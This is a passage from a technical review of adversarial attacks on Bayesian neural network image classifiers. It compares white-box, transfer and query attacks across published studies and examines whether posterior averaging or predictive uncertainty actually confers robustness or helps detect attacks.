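In November 2017, Rawat and colleagues published the first study to attack several kinds of BNN using both the BNNs' own gradients and images made on another network. Accuracy fell under both attacks, and uncertainty rose. The researchers concluded that BNNs could be considered for detecting adversarial examples. Later work with iterated attacks has superseded that conclusion, but the study is still a useful starting point because it measured both accuracy and uncertainty under both types of attack.

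### Four networks and two sources of gradient

All four BNNs classified MNIST digits. Three used approximations described earlier (Bayes by Backprop, probabilistic backpropagation and Monte Carlo dropout). The fourth used a *variational matrix Gaussian*, a form of variational inference that treats all the weights of a layer as one matrix and describes their spread with one covariance for the rows and another for the columns. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, Bayes by Backprop fits 10,000 standard deviations, one per weight, while the simplest matrix Gaussian needs only 100 row variances and 100 column variances.

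The networks also differed in architecture. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output units, while a convolutional layer slides the same small filters across the whole image.

| Network | Layers | Source of the 100 Monte Carlo samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | Fully connected | Draws of the weights |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | Fully connected | Draws from a bell curve over the outputs |
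| Variational matrix Gaussian | Fully connected | Draws of the weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Convolutional | Passes with random units set to zero |

In the white-box test, Rawat and colleagues took one FGSM step along the gradient of each BNN's averaged prediction, so each BNN faced images made specifically for it. In the black-box test, they ran FGSM on an independently trained ordinary convolutional network (CNN) and gave the resulting images to the BNNs. They measured accuracy, predictive entropy, mutual information and variation ratio as the perturbation grew.

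### Accuracy fell and uncertainty rose

Larger perturbations reduced accuracy in both arms and raised all three uncertainty measures. The rise in mutual information and variation ratio matters more than the rise in entropy because those two measures track disagreement among draws, which researchers expected to see on images far from the training data.

Rawat and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the test images, and the BNNs became uncertain about those in much the same way. This supports the idea that uncertainty responds to unfamiliar images in general. It is a mixed result for a detector, which could flag noisy images too, even though noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size. If a network's score is linear in the image and its gradient has the same magnitude at all 784 pixels, an FGSM step of ε moves the score 28 times as far as Gaussian noise with standard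 deviation ε typically does, because the effects of noise at different pixels mostly cancel.

Later measurements on other networks show how much more an attack can reduce accuracy than noise does. Feng and colleagues tested an HMC network on MNIST with noise whose standard deviation was 0.3, equal to their attack budget. On an equal mix of normal and noisy images, its selective accuracy averaged 99.95% over all rejection rates. An average that high requires the network to have classified about 90% or more of the noisy images correctly before rejecting any. A single FGSM step with the same budget cut its accuracy to 21%. If a detector flags noisy images as readily as attacked ones, many of the images it flags will be ones the network would have classified correctly.

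Rawat and colleagues also plotted class probability against mutual information for individual images. A digit that the network recognises easily has a high class probability and low mutual information. Attacked images tended to move away from that corner of the plot, as noisy ones did. All the attacked images in these plots were transferred from the surrogate CNN at ε = 0.5, a very large budget, so the plots don't show how the BNNs responded to images made with their own gradients.

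Contrary to the general pattern, the network trained with probabilistic backpropagation was confident about some images of meaningless noise, which look nothing like handwritten digits. A BNN that is confident about even a few such images does not reliably become less certain away from its training data. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) discusses the same weakness in ordinary networks, where researchers call these inputs "rubbish class examples" or "fooling images".

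### Why confident errors do not appear in the plots

The two axes of those plots depend on each other. As Smith and Gal point out, mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because the difference between the two is the draws' average entropy, which cannot be negative. Predictive entropy is small whenever one class has nearly all the averaged probability. For ten classes, this puts the following ceilings on mutual information:

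| Averaged probability of the top class | Highest possible mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.078 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 |

No image can have both a class probability of 0.99 and a mutual information of 0.5. If an attack raises the averaged probability of a wrong class to 0.99, mutual information must be low, even if the attack wasn't designed to reduce it. Smith and Gal describe low entropy as a side effect of attacks, which work by lowering the probability of the current class or raising that of a chosen one.

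A single FGSM step often doesn't push an image far into the wrong class. The true class may have lost most of its probability without any other class gaining enough to make the prediction confident. The network is then wrong but uncertain, so a detector can use the uncertainty to flag the image. More steps can push the image further into the wrong class, and when Feng and colleagues later attacked BNNs with 40 steps, uncertainty was no longer a useful warning.

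### Earlier results in 2017

Li and Gal (2017) saw uncertainty rise under attack in dropout networks before Rawat and colleagues did, in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*. They wanted to correct variational inference's tendency to produce draws that are too similar. This happens because the method penalises an approximate posterior for covering weight settings that the true posterior rules out, but not for missing settings that the true posterior favours.

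Alpha-divergences are a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, with a number α that sets the balance between those two kinds of error. As α approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary variational inference. At α = 1, the penalty falls on what the approximation misses. For a classifier, the loss on one training image becomes

−(1/α) ln((1/M) Σₘ qₘ^α)

where qₘ is the probability that draw m gives to the true class. A case with two draws shows what α does:

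| Probabilities from the two draws | Loss as α → 0 | Loss at α = 0.5 | Loss at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average is 0.5 in both rows. Ordinary variational inference gives a higher loss when the draws disagree, so training pushes them together. At α = 1 the loss depends only on the average, so the draws can differ without raising it.

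Li and Gal trained fully connected dropout networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, using α = 0, 0.5 and 1, and compared them with a deterministic network of the same shape. Each dropout prediction averaged 10 draws. Their first attack was a single FGSM step of up to 0.5, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The dropout networks kept more of their accuracy than the deterministic network, especially the one trained with α = 1. With a step of 0.2, the deterministic network confidently misclassified a 7 that still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but their predictive entropy was high and kept rising as the step grew.

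Li and Gal then tried a stronger, targeted attack, which used 40 steps of size 0.01 to try to make the networks classify other digits as 0. The dropout networks resisted longer than the deterministic one and were still fairly uncertain at the end. By the time they became confident in the target class, the images had begun to look like zeros to a person too. A confident answer of "0" is hardly an error for such images, so this test provides little evidence about confident mistakes on images that still look like the original digit.

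Li and Gal's choice of measure also limits the result. They attributed the rise to epistemic uncertainty, but they plotted predictive entropy. The targeted attack smoothly changed one digit into another, so the entropy may have been high simply because the intermediate images were ambiguous. Measuring mutual information would have separated the two explanations. Rawat and colleagues measured it, but only under a single-step attack. Li and Gal presented the experiment as a demonstration of their uncertainty estimates and wrote that adversarial inputs needed much more research.

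Another paper from the same year, *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017), had already found the effect to be less general. It introduced a more flexible approximate posterior and compared it with several others under FGSM attack, using a small convolutional network and 100 draws. On MNIST, accuracy with the new posterior dropped almost immediately to near chance, but entropy rose almost to its maximum, so the network's high uncertainty matched its poor accuracy. The dropout network was more accurate under attack but stayed overconfident, with an average probability above 0.7 for its top class. On a five-class subset of CIFAR-10, every method was overconfident.

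This result for dropout is hard to reconcile with Li and Gal's. Both tests attacked dropout networks on MNIST with FGSM, but only one found that entropy clearly indicated an attack. One network was convolutional and the other fully connected, which may explain the difference, though the training settings could also have mattered. The CIFAR-10 result is a more serious problem for using uncertainty to detect attacks. It came out eight months before Rawat and colleagues' study and showed that the rise in uncertainty could disappear on small colour photographs, even under a single-step attack.

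In July 2017, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani had already compared the two kinds of access in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*. They attacked a hybrid model with FGSM images made with its own gradients and with images transferred from an ordinary CNN. The hybrid was not a BNN, because its lower layers had fixed weights and only the top, a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), was Bayesian. On MNIST, the hybrid made more errors on the transferred images than on those made with its own gradients. Its entropy on the transferred images rose towards the maximum as the perturbation grew.

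The black-box attack should not have beaten the white-box attack if both were as strong as they could be, because a white-box attacker can also train a CNN and submit images crafted to fool it. The hybrid's gradients must have been a poor guide to the images that would fool the hybrid. Bradshaw and colleagues suggested that, because the Gaussian process is nonlinear, a step away from one class may not lead towards another.

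### What the two arms compare

The same problem affects any attempt to use Rawat and colleagues' two arms to measure how much an attacker gains from access to the target. Each arm used one gradient for one step, so a difference in accuracy shows only which of the two gradients worked better. A stronger method might have changed either result.

The white-box and black-box tests also used different architectures. For the three fully connected BNNs, the white-box gradient came from a fully connected Bayesian network and the black-box gradient came from a convolutional deterministic one. The two tests therefore differed in the attacker's access, the type of layers and the treatment of the weights. Adversarial images often transfer less well between different architectures, so a fully connected BNN could look robust to black-box attacks simply because the surrogate was convolutional. The dropout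 network was convolutional like the surrogate, so its two results are easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with those of the other three BNNs.

Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid, which has a Bayesian top layer, made fewer errors on the transferred images than the CNN used to create them. A deeper ordinary CNN did about as well as the hybrid, so much of the advantage may come from being a different network from the surrogate rather than from the Bayesian layer.

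A cleaner design would attack each BNN with two surrogates, one fully connected and one convolutional, and would include a deterministic network with the same architecture as each BNN. Comparing the surrogates would measure the effect of architecture, and comparing each BNN with its deterministic counterpart would measure the effect of averaging over weights.

This problem affects the finding about uncertainty less, because that finding doesn't require comparing the arms. Uncertainty rose both when the perturbations came from the BNN's own gradient and when they came from a CNN. Within the conditions tested, this is good evidence that the rise did not depend on one source of perturbations.

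### From rising uncertainty to detection

Those conditions favoured detection. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could withstand the best possible attack at that size. FGSM instead moves every pixel as far as the budget allows. A black background pixel either stays black or becomes mid-grey, depending on the sign of the gradient, which leaves the digit covered in heavy speckle. MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, so these images look very different from the training data, and a BNN ought to be uncertain about them. A perturbation small enough to leave the image looking normal would be a harder test.

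A detector also needs a threshold, and Rawat and colleagues did not set one or report a false-positive rate. Average uncertainty can rise clearly while many attacks still go undetected. Suppose 100 attacked images fool a network, 80 of them with a predictive entropy of 1.5 and the other 20 with 0.05. The average is 1.21, far above that of typical normal digits. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches the 80 but accepts the other 20, which are the images an attacker would want to use. Average curves also do not show how many normal digits a lower threshold would reject.

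No attacker in the study tried to keep uncertainty low. The white-box attacker could have computed the gradient of the entropy but used only the gradient of the classification loss. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* observed in 2025 that most tests of Bayesian models still used standard attacks on the prediction, and that attacks designed to change the uncertainty were rare.

The conclusion that BNNs "can be considered" for detection was modest enough to fit this evidence, which gave a reason for further research. Other papers soon described the result in stronger terms. Smith and Gal cited the study, along with Li and Gal's, as showing that dropout uncertainty can be a good proxy for detecting adversarial examples, but added that such work had concentrated on toy problems such as MNIST. In 2024, Feng and colleagues listed the study among papers claiming good detection,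 but objected that it had analysed only weak FGSM attacks on MNIST.

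## How often is a Bayesian network fooled in each setting?

An attack on a BNN can fail because the attacker lacks access to the network, or because averaging over the posterior makes the network harder to fool. Separating these effects takes four measurements. The attacker crafts images either on the target itself or on an independent surrogate, and the target is either deterministic or Bayesian. The accuracies in this table are made up:

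| Target | Images crafted on the target | Images crafted on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2% | 70% |
| Bayesian | 2% | 75% |

In this example, accuracy is about 70 percentage points higher when the attacker has no access to the target. The posterior adds 5 points against images made with a surrogate and none against images made with the target's gradients. A researcher who measured only the top-left and bottom-right cases would see accuracy rise from 2% to 75% and might attribute the whole increase to the posterior.

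A fair comparison also needs the same budget, architecture and training data in all four cases, and the same number of weight draws whenever the target is Bayesian. An ordinary surrogate probably resembles an ordinary target more than it resembles a Bayesian one, so a thorough test would use both ordinary and Bayesian surrogates.

### Traffic signs and satellite images

Pang and colleagues tested BNNs on German traffic signs in 43 classes and on satellite images to be labeled as showing a plane or not. These images are closer to safety-critical uses than handwritten digits are. They trained one ordinary CNN and six BNNs, all with the standard VGG-16 convolutional architecture. The BNNs used different forms of variational inference. Two had random weights in every layer, and the other four had them only in the final classification layers. Before any attack, all seven networks classified 95%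 to 97% of the traffic signs correctly.

The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack at an L∞ budget of 0.10, averaged over five runs. The momentum iterative method is a version of I-FGSM that keeps part of its previous direction at each step.

| Attack | CNN, traffic signs | Six BNNs, traffic signs | CNN, satellite | Six BNNs, satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.8% | 53.4–60.0% | 45.4% | 55.8–62.8% |
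| PGD | 2.4% | 73.1–78.8% | 1.8% | 20.7–28.4% |
| Momentum iterative | 2.3% | 54.0–62.9% | 1.8% | 19.9–26.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 67.9–85.7% | 15.5% | 72.6–77.8% |
| SPSA | 3.3% | 3.8% | 49.7% | 60.3–66.5% |

Under PGD, the CNN kept 2.43% accuracy on traffic signs, while the six BNNs kept 73% to 79%. On satellite images, the BNNs still did better than the CNN, but their accuracy was only 21% to 28%. Pang and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian approach greatly improves performance, especially against white-box attacks.

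Every adversarial image was crafted on the CNN and then given to all seven networks, so FGSM and PGD were white-box attacks on the CNN but transfer attacks on the BNNs. The paper's abstract correctly describes robustness to attacks generated against a deterministic network, but the results and conclusions call the attacks white-box. The Square Attack and SPSA normally query the target, but here they also queried only the CNN, so the results don't show how well either one works when a BNN's random outputs guide the search.

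The study therefore measured an ordinary network on images made with its own gradients, and BNNs on images made with another network's gradients. It did not test a second CNN, trained from a different random starting point, on the images the BNNs saw. On traffic signs, the gap under PGD between the CNN and the average BNN was 74 points. If a second CNN had kept 70% accuracy, access to the network's own gradients would explain about 68 of those points; if it had kept only 10%, about 8. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) also lacks this comparison, as it tests an MNIST BNN on FGSM images crafted on the matching ordinary network.

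Another problem is that the SPSA row can't be compared with the others as an attack at ε = 0.10. On traffic signs, SPSA's largest pixel change averaged 0.290, almost three times the budget. Raising the budget to 0.15 hardly changed this figure (0.293), so the limit was apparently not enforced. On satellite images the average was 0.212. Pang and colleagues attributed SPSA's success on traffic signs to its large, visible changes.

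### Signs that the images transferred poorly

On traffic signs, PGD was much stronger than FGSM against the CNN but weaker against the BNNs, which classified about 76% of the PGD images and 57% of the FGSM images correctly. This often happens in transfer attacks, because each step of an iterated attack fits the image more closely to one network, including features of that network that others don't share.

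In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) turned the BNN into an ordinary network by fixing every weight at its posterior mean, then attacked this network as a surrogate. FGSM images made on the surrogate fooled the BNN about as often as FGSM images made with five posterior draws on MNIST or seven on FashionMNIST. PGD images overfitted to the surrogate and worked less well on the BNN, so the team used only FGSM with this surrogate.

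Perturbation size may explain part of the difference in Pang and colleagues' results. The largest pixel change averaged 0.056 for PGD and 0.071 for FGSM, although both had a budget of 0.10. The momentum method, which averaged 0.092, did about as well as PGD against the CNN but fooled the BNNs more often. On satellite images, PGD was the stronger attack against both the BNNs and the CNN. These images have only two classes, so an image pushed out of one class must end up in the other, which may make transfer easier.

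Tests with random noise also suggest that most of the BNNs were not generally robust. On noisy traffic signs, the four BNNs with random weights only in their final layers did only about as well as the CNN. They kept 73% to 79% accuracy with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, compared with 77% for the CNN. With speckle noise, they kept 10% to 17%, compared with 15% for the CNN. These four BNNs had a large advantage only on images crafted to fool the CNN, keeping 73% to 77% accuracy on the PGD images that reduced the CNN to 2.43%. The two BNNs with random weights throughout handled noise better than the CNN, with 81% to 84% on salt-and-pepper noise and 27% to 34% on speckle noise, so some of their robustness may be real.

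Ordinary networks also resist many images crafted on other networks. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), PGD images crafted on ResNet-50 fooled it every time, but they fooled four other undefended classifiers only 49% to 63% of the time, or 69% to 84% with twice the budget. Even when the two networks shared an architecture, the single-network attacks by Gubri and colleagues failed on about 22% of CIFAR-10 images and 42% of ImageNet images.

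These rates can depend heavily on the surrogate. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares ordinary surrogates with surrogates hardened by training on attacked images. The ordinary surrogates' success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 was higher by an average of 35 percentage points, while the hardened surrogates did better against hardened targets by about 6 points. A BNN's accuracy on attack images made with one CNN is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against a black-box attacker, who could try several surrogates and use the best.

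### When the attacker has the posterior

Feng and colleagues attacked each network with its own gradients, a comparison that Pang and colleagues' design leaves out. PGD took 40 steps, with 10 draws per step. The table gives accuracy under attack for a four-layer CNN on MNIST (ε = 0.3) and FashionMNIST (ε = 0.1), and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255). They did not run HMC on CIFAR-10.

| Network | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion, FGSM | Fashion, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
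|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.44% | 0.57% | 32.79% | 6.73% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.19% | 0.52% | 18.45% | 5.37% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.60% | 0.64% | 13.95% | 5.50% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space inference | 41.94% | 0.60% | 23.93% | 5.45% | 43.85% | 5.18% |
| Deterministic | 37.18% | 1.10% | 34.73% | 8.02% | 23.95% | 4.74% |

PGD reduced every network's accuracy to below the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, the three BNNs and the deterministic network were within about one percentage point of one another. On the other two datasets, the deterministic network kept slightly more accuracy than any BNN. A poor approximation of the posterior could explain why dropout or variational inference failed, but it is a much less convincing explanation for HMC, which kept only 0.57% accuracy on MNIST.

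The results under FGSM are less consistent. On CIFAR-10 it left the BNNs with 26% to 44% accuracy and the deterministic network with 24%, so this attack alone might suggest that the posterior helps. On FashionMNIST, the deterministic network was more accurate under FGSM than any of the BNNs. Because FGSM relies on a linear approximation, these differences may reflect the shape of each network's loss more than the number of nearby images that fool it.

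Attacks this strong could hide a modest Bayesian advantage, because every network's accuracy falls to near zero. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller budgets, and again found no significant difference between the BNNs and the deterministic networks. In *Adv-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) had already found that a BNN with no other defence was no more robust than an ordinary network to PGD that drew new weights at each step.

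### A study that found the opposite

Uchendu, Menart and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that BNNs are more robust than ordinary networks even when the attacker knows their parameters. They trained ordinary and Bayesian versions of VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. They used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of 10,000 aircraft photographs to be classified by manufacturer (30 classes). The attacks included FGSM and PGD with 10 or 40 steps, at L∞ budgets up to 0.07.

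In every experiment, at least one BNN did better than the ordinary networks. This is a lenient standard because only one of the two BNNs had to do better each time. The Bayesian VGG was also trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, while all the other networks used the Adam optimiser. Even before any attack, the best accuracy on the aircraft task was only 58.6%. Uchendu and colleagues plotted accuracy under attack as curves and gave no table of values. Feng and colleagues describe the claimed improvement as marginal.

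Uchendu and colleagues also tried *expectation over transformation* (EOT), an attack designed for randomized networks, with 30 samples at each of 40 steps. On CIFAR-10, it did about as well as the simpler attacks. They suggested that the dataset might be the reason, but ordinary PGD already uses newly sampled weights at every step, so the extra averaging may have added little. On the aircraft photographs, the BNNs remained more accurate than the ordinary networks under EOT.

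Their account of EOT describes averaging over random changes to the image, such as a slight tilt. A BNN's randomness is in its weights, so the attacker needs to average over weight draws. An attack that ran the network 30 times might have averaged over both, if each run drew new weights. It is unclear from the description whether this happened, and Feng and colleagues could not check because the code is not public. They also report finding no released code for Pang and colleagues' study.

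The EOT version of PGD took about 10 days on CIFAR-10 and 53 days on the aircraft photographs. This makes evaluation slow but gives a defender little protection. If the 10 days covered CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images once, each image took about 86 seconds, and an attacker with one image to alter could easily wait that long.

Uchendu and colleagues also trained a Bayesian and an ordinary DenseNet on images attacked with 10-step PGD at a budget of 0.03. On CIFAR-10, the two networks' accuracy curves crossed at that budget, and the Bayesian version was better only above it. The standard CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, is close to the crossing point, so the posterior made almost no difference there. On the aircraft photographs, the Bayesian version was clearly better. Part of this advantage may come from being better at classifying aircraft in general, since it was also the most accurate network on normal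 aircraft images.

### When searching works better than the gradient

A BNN may resist PGD because few nearby images fool it, or because its gradients are a poor guide to the ones that do. Yuan and colleagues tested this by attacking the same BNNs with PGD and with three methods that don't need access to the BNN's gradients: a genetic search, finite differences, and an ordinary surrogate trained on the BNN's outputs. The networks were small and fully connected, with five kinds of posterior, including HMC, Bayes by Backprop and SWAG. The L∞ budget was 0.1 on MNIST, a third of what Feng and colleagues used, and 0.05 on FashionMNIST, half of what they used.

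On MNIST, the genetic search fooled the networks on more images than PGD did for every posterior. PGD barely affected the HMC networks, which kept about 95% accuracy, but the genetic search fooled them on up to 40% of the images that had survived gradient attacks. That would leave accuracy at about 57% in the worst case. Attacks from the ordinary surrogate also fooled the HMC networks considerably more often than PGD did, though less often than the genetic search. Finite differences did about as well as PGD, as one would expect if the gradient itself was uninformative.

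PGD worked better against cruder posteriors and cut the accuracy of the SWAG networks on MNIST to about 10%. On FashionMNIST, the genetic search outperformed PGD by up to 30% against HMC. For the other posteriors, PGD was the best attack, and the genetic search was nearly as effective.

In the HMC results, an attacker who could only query the network did better than one who had its gradients. As with the hybrid model that Bradshaw and colleagues attacked, this suggests that the gradient attack was weak. PGD took only five steps, but Yuan and colleagues pointed out that each step requires sampling the weights many times. They estimated that their attack took as much computation as 1,000 steps against an ordinary network.

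More steps with fewer draws look like a better use of that computation. Five steps with 100 draws each take 500 backward passes, before counting any restart. Feng and colleagues used 40 steps with 10 draws each, which take 400, and their attack reduced an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 0.57%. The two results are not directly comparable, because their perturbation budget was three times as large and their network was convolutional. They also found that faulty gradient calculations had produced the near-immunity to PGD in some related studies.

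Yuan and colleagues did not attack an ordinary network. They noted that their BNNs were still considerably more robust than ordinary networks in other published work, but those networks had faced different tests. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) includes results from gradient-free attacks in its evidence that BNNs are more robust. A direct comparison would run the same genetic search, with the same number of queries, on an ordinary network with the same layers.

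### Recent work

The newest studies of BNNs mostly don't make this comparison. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, both from 2025, use gradient attacks on variational BNNs trained on MNIST. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to run transfer or query attacks on both BNNs and matched ordinary networks.

The closest recent experiment used a network with random activations instead of random weights. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to one layer of a small convolutional network and retrained the later layers. They matched the shape of the noise to the changes that attacks cause in that layer, so the noise does not represent uncertainty about the weights. The table gives accuracy on FashionMNIST at an attack budget of 0.16. AutoPGD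 is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Attack | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 0% |
| AutoPGD | 33% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 6% |

Without noise, the Square Attack was nearly as effective as PGD. With noise, the network's accuracy was 40 points higher under the Square Attack than under PGD, as expected if noisy scores disrupt the attack's search, though a BNN that averages 100 draws would probably gain less.

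Another explanation is possible, because the paper's description of the method doesn't specify whether the attacks ran on the noisy network or on the noise-free network it came from. If they ran on the noise-free one, all four were transfer attacks, and the results have the same problem as Pang and colleagues'.

### Access or the posterior?

Each of the four cases has some evidence, but no single study measured all four under the same conditions.

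| Target | Images crafted with the target's gradients | Images crafted on a surrogate or by querying |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Pang and colleagues; Feng and colleagues; Uchendu and colleagues | Gubri and colleagues; *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* |
| Bayesian | Feng and colleagues; Uchendu and colleagues; Yuan and colleagues | Pang and colleagues; Rawat and colleagues; Yuan and colleagues |

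The evidence is strongest for attackers who have the target's gradients. In Feng and colleagues' results, the posterior gives almost no benefit against these attackers. Uchendu and colleagues disagree, but their results are harder to check and their comparisons are less closely matched.

The posterior's benefit against attackers without access is still unknown. In the studies of ordinary networks, between 22% and 51% of transferred attacks failed (excluding the larger budget), which gives a rough idea of how much protection comes from lack of access alone. Lack of access could easily account for the entire 22-point gap between Pang and colleagues' CNN and their average BNN under PGD on satellite images.

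The 74-point gap on traffic signs is larger than any of those failure rates. It may partly reflect a real Bayesian advantage against transferred images, but PGD images may also transfer unusually badly on this dataset. We can't rule that out from the ordinary-network figures, which come from other images, budgets and architectures. Rawat and colleagues found that FGSM images from an ordinary CNN transferred easily to their MNIST BNNs, so any Bayesian advantage doesn't hold in every setting.

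Two CNNs and two BNNs with the same architecture, each trained from a different random start, would be enough to measure how often a BNN is fooled in each setting. Testing every network on the adversarial images crafted on each of the four would cover the white-box case and the black-box case with both CNN and BNN surrogates.

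## Why did some studies find Bayesian networks almost immune to gradient attacks?

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) reported that an HMC network kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under attack. They also proved that, under certain conditions, averaging over the posterior reduces the gradient to zero. Real networks don't meet those conditions, and faults in the attack code made the tested networks look more robust than they were. In 2024, Feng and colleagues used PGD to cut an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 0.57%.

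### How averaging can cancel a gradient

If a corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every MNIST training image, the training data cannot determine the weights that a fully connected network multiplies it by, because the product is always zero. Ordinary training may leave these weights near their random starting values, which lets an attacker shift the network's scores by brightening the pixel.

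In a BNN, the exact posterior for those weights is the same as the prior, which is usually a bell curve centred on zero. Brightening the pixel raises the true class's score in some draws and lowers it at the same rate in equally probable draws. Almost every draw has a nonzero gradient at that pixel, but the gradients average to zero.

Carbone and colleagues extended this idea to every direction that leads off the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that natural images occupy. Their theorem assumes unlimited training data, an exact posterior, and a very large network trained until its loss is zero everywhere on the manifold. The manifold must be smooth almost everywhere, and the prior must not favour any of the networks that fit the data equally well. The argument has four steps:

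1. The loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, so it doesn't change when an image moves along it. Any remaining gradient points straight off the manifold.
2. Suppose one set of weights has the gradient v at some image. A large enough network has another set of weights that makes the same predictions on the manifold but has the gradient −v at that image.
3. Both sets fit the training data equally well and the prior treats them alike, so they have equal posterior weight.
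4. Averaging over such pairs gives a gradient of zero.

Even if every network has an opposite, the average in the second step is zero only if the posterior gives the networks on each side the same total probability. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, by Bortolussi and the rest of the same team, describes the 2020 result as a conjecture and proves a narrower version of it.

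The new proof relies on the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with a Gaussian prior behaves like a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process makes predictions by comparing a new image x with each training image xᵢ. In the simplest case, the similarity depends on the dot product of the two images, and the average prediction is

Σᵢ cᵢ g(x · xᵢ)

where g is a smooth function and the numbers cᵢ come from the training data. The slope of this prediction in a direction v is

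Σᵢ cᵢ g′(x · xᵢ) (v · xᵢ)

If the manifold is a flat subspace and v is perpendicular to it, then v · xᵢ is zero for every training image, so the slope is zero too, regardless of the number of training images. But the gradient along the manifold vanishes only if the network fits the data almost perfectly.

Real images are unlikely to lie on a flat manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues expect, but did not prove, that the cancellation holds approximately on a curved one, because in many Gaussian processes only nearby training images strongly influence a prediction.

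### What a zero gradient leaves open

The theorem describes the slope on the manifold, but an attack moves the image off it. For a wide fully connected network, the similarity also depends on x · x, the squared length of the new image. Moving the image a distance t in a perpendicular direction adds t² to x · x. This doesn't affect the slope at t = 0 but usually changes it at larger t.

For example, suppose a two-class network's averaged probability for the true class is 0.9 − 8t² when the image is shifted by t. At t = 0 the slope is zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow. PGD starts from a random nearby point, such as t = 0.01, where the slope is −0.16. This slope is small, but PGD uses only its sign, so it still moves the image further from t = 0. At t = 0.3 the true class's probability has fallen to 0.18, and the network misclassifies the image.

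Carbone and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They noted that FGSM also ignores the size of the gradient, so an extremely small gradient can still produce an effective attack if its signs carry information.

In finite networks, the gradient cancels only partly. Bortolussi and colleagues measured this in a small regression problem whose data lay on a straight line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient off the line was 0.123 for an ordinary network and between 0.013 and 0.048 for the HMC networks, depending on how much noise the model assumed in the data. The ordinary network's gradient also shrank with width, from 0.434 at 16 units, so width may account for some of the effect.

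The theorem also does not cover attacks that use no gradient. A search method compares the network's predictions on different images, and those predictions can differ greatly even if the gradient at the starting image is zero. For example, Yuan and colleagues' genetic search fooled HMC networks on many images where gradient attacks had failed.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the finite-difference attack ZOO and found it much less effective against BNNs than against ordinary networks. But if the true gradient is close to zero, ZOO's estimate will be too, so ZOO is a poor test of whether other search methods would succeed.

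### The original experiments

Carbone and colleagues tested fully trained networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST with a budget of 0.1. They used 500 images, 250 posterior draws to compute each gradient, and 15 steps of PGD. For comparison, they changed each pixel by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The table gives accuracy after each change.

| Dataset and posterior | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
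| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random signs reduced accuracy more than either gradient attack in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that vanishing gradients had made FGSM and PGD ineffective. That reading is reasonable, but the failure of those attacks doesn't make the networks robust. On MNIST, random changes within the same budget caused the HMC network to misclassify images that the gradient attacks had missed. These changes reduced its accuracy to 85%, so its robust accuracy could not have been higher than that.

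The researchers also showed that the averaged gradient shrinks as the number of draws grows, levelling off near zero at about 100 draws. Averaging would shorten the gradient somewhat even if the theorem did not apply. In the simplified picture used earlier for surrogates, each network's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated individual part of length 3. The gradient of one draw is then 3.16 long, and the average over 100 draws is 1.04 long. The average is only a third as long, but it can guide an attacker much better because its cosine with the shared part is 0.96 instead of 0.32.

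A third experiment covered more than 1,000 networks. Among HMC networks, the more accurate ones changed their predictions less under FGSM, whereas ordinary networks showed the opposite. Variational networks behaved more like ordinary ones. However, the three groups were attacked with different budgets, and the measurements used a single gradient step. If more accurate networks also had larger scores before the softmax, a numerical fault in the attack could have produced the same pattern.

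### Three faults in the attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the public code for both papers and found three faults. After correcting them, they attacked the MNIST networks again.

| Posterior and attack | Originally reported | Re-evaluated |
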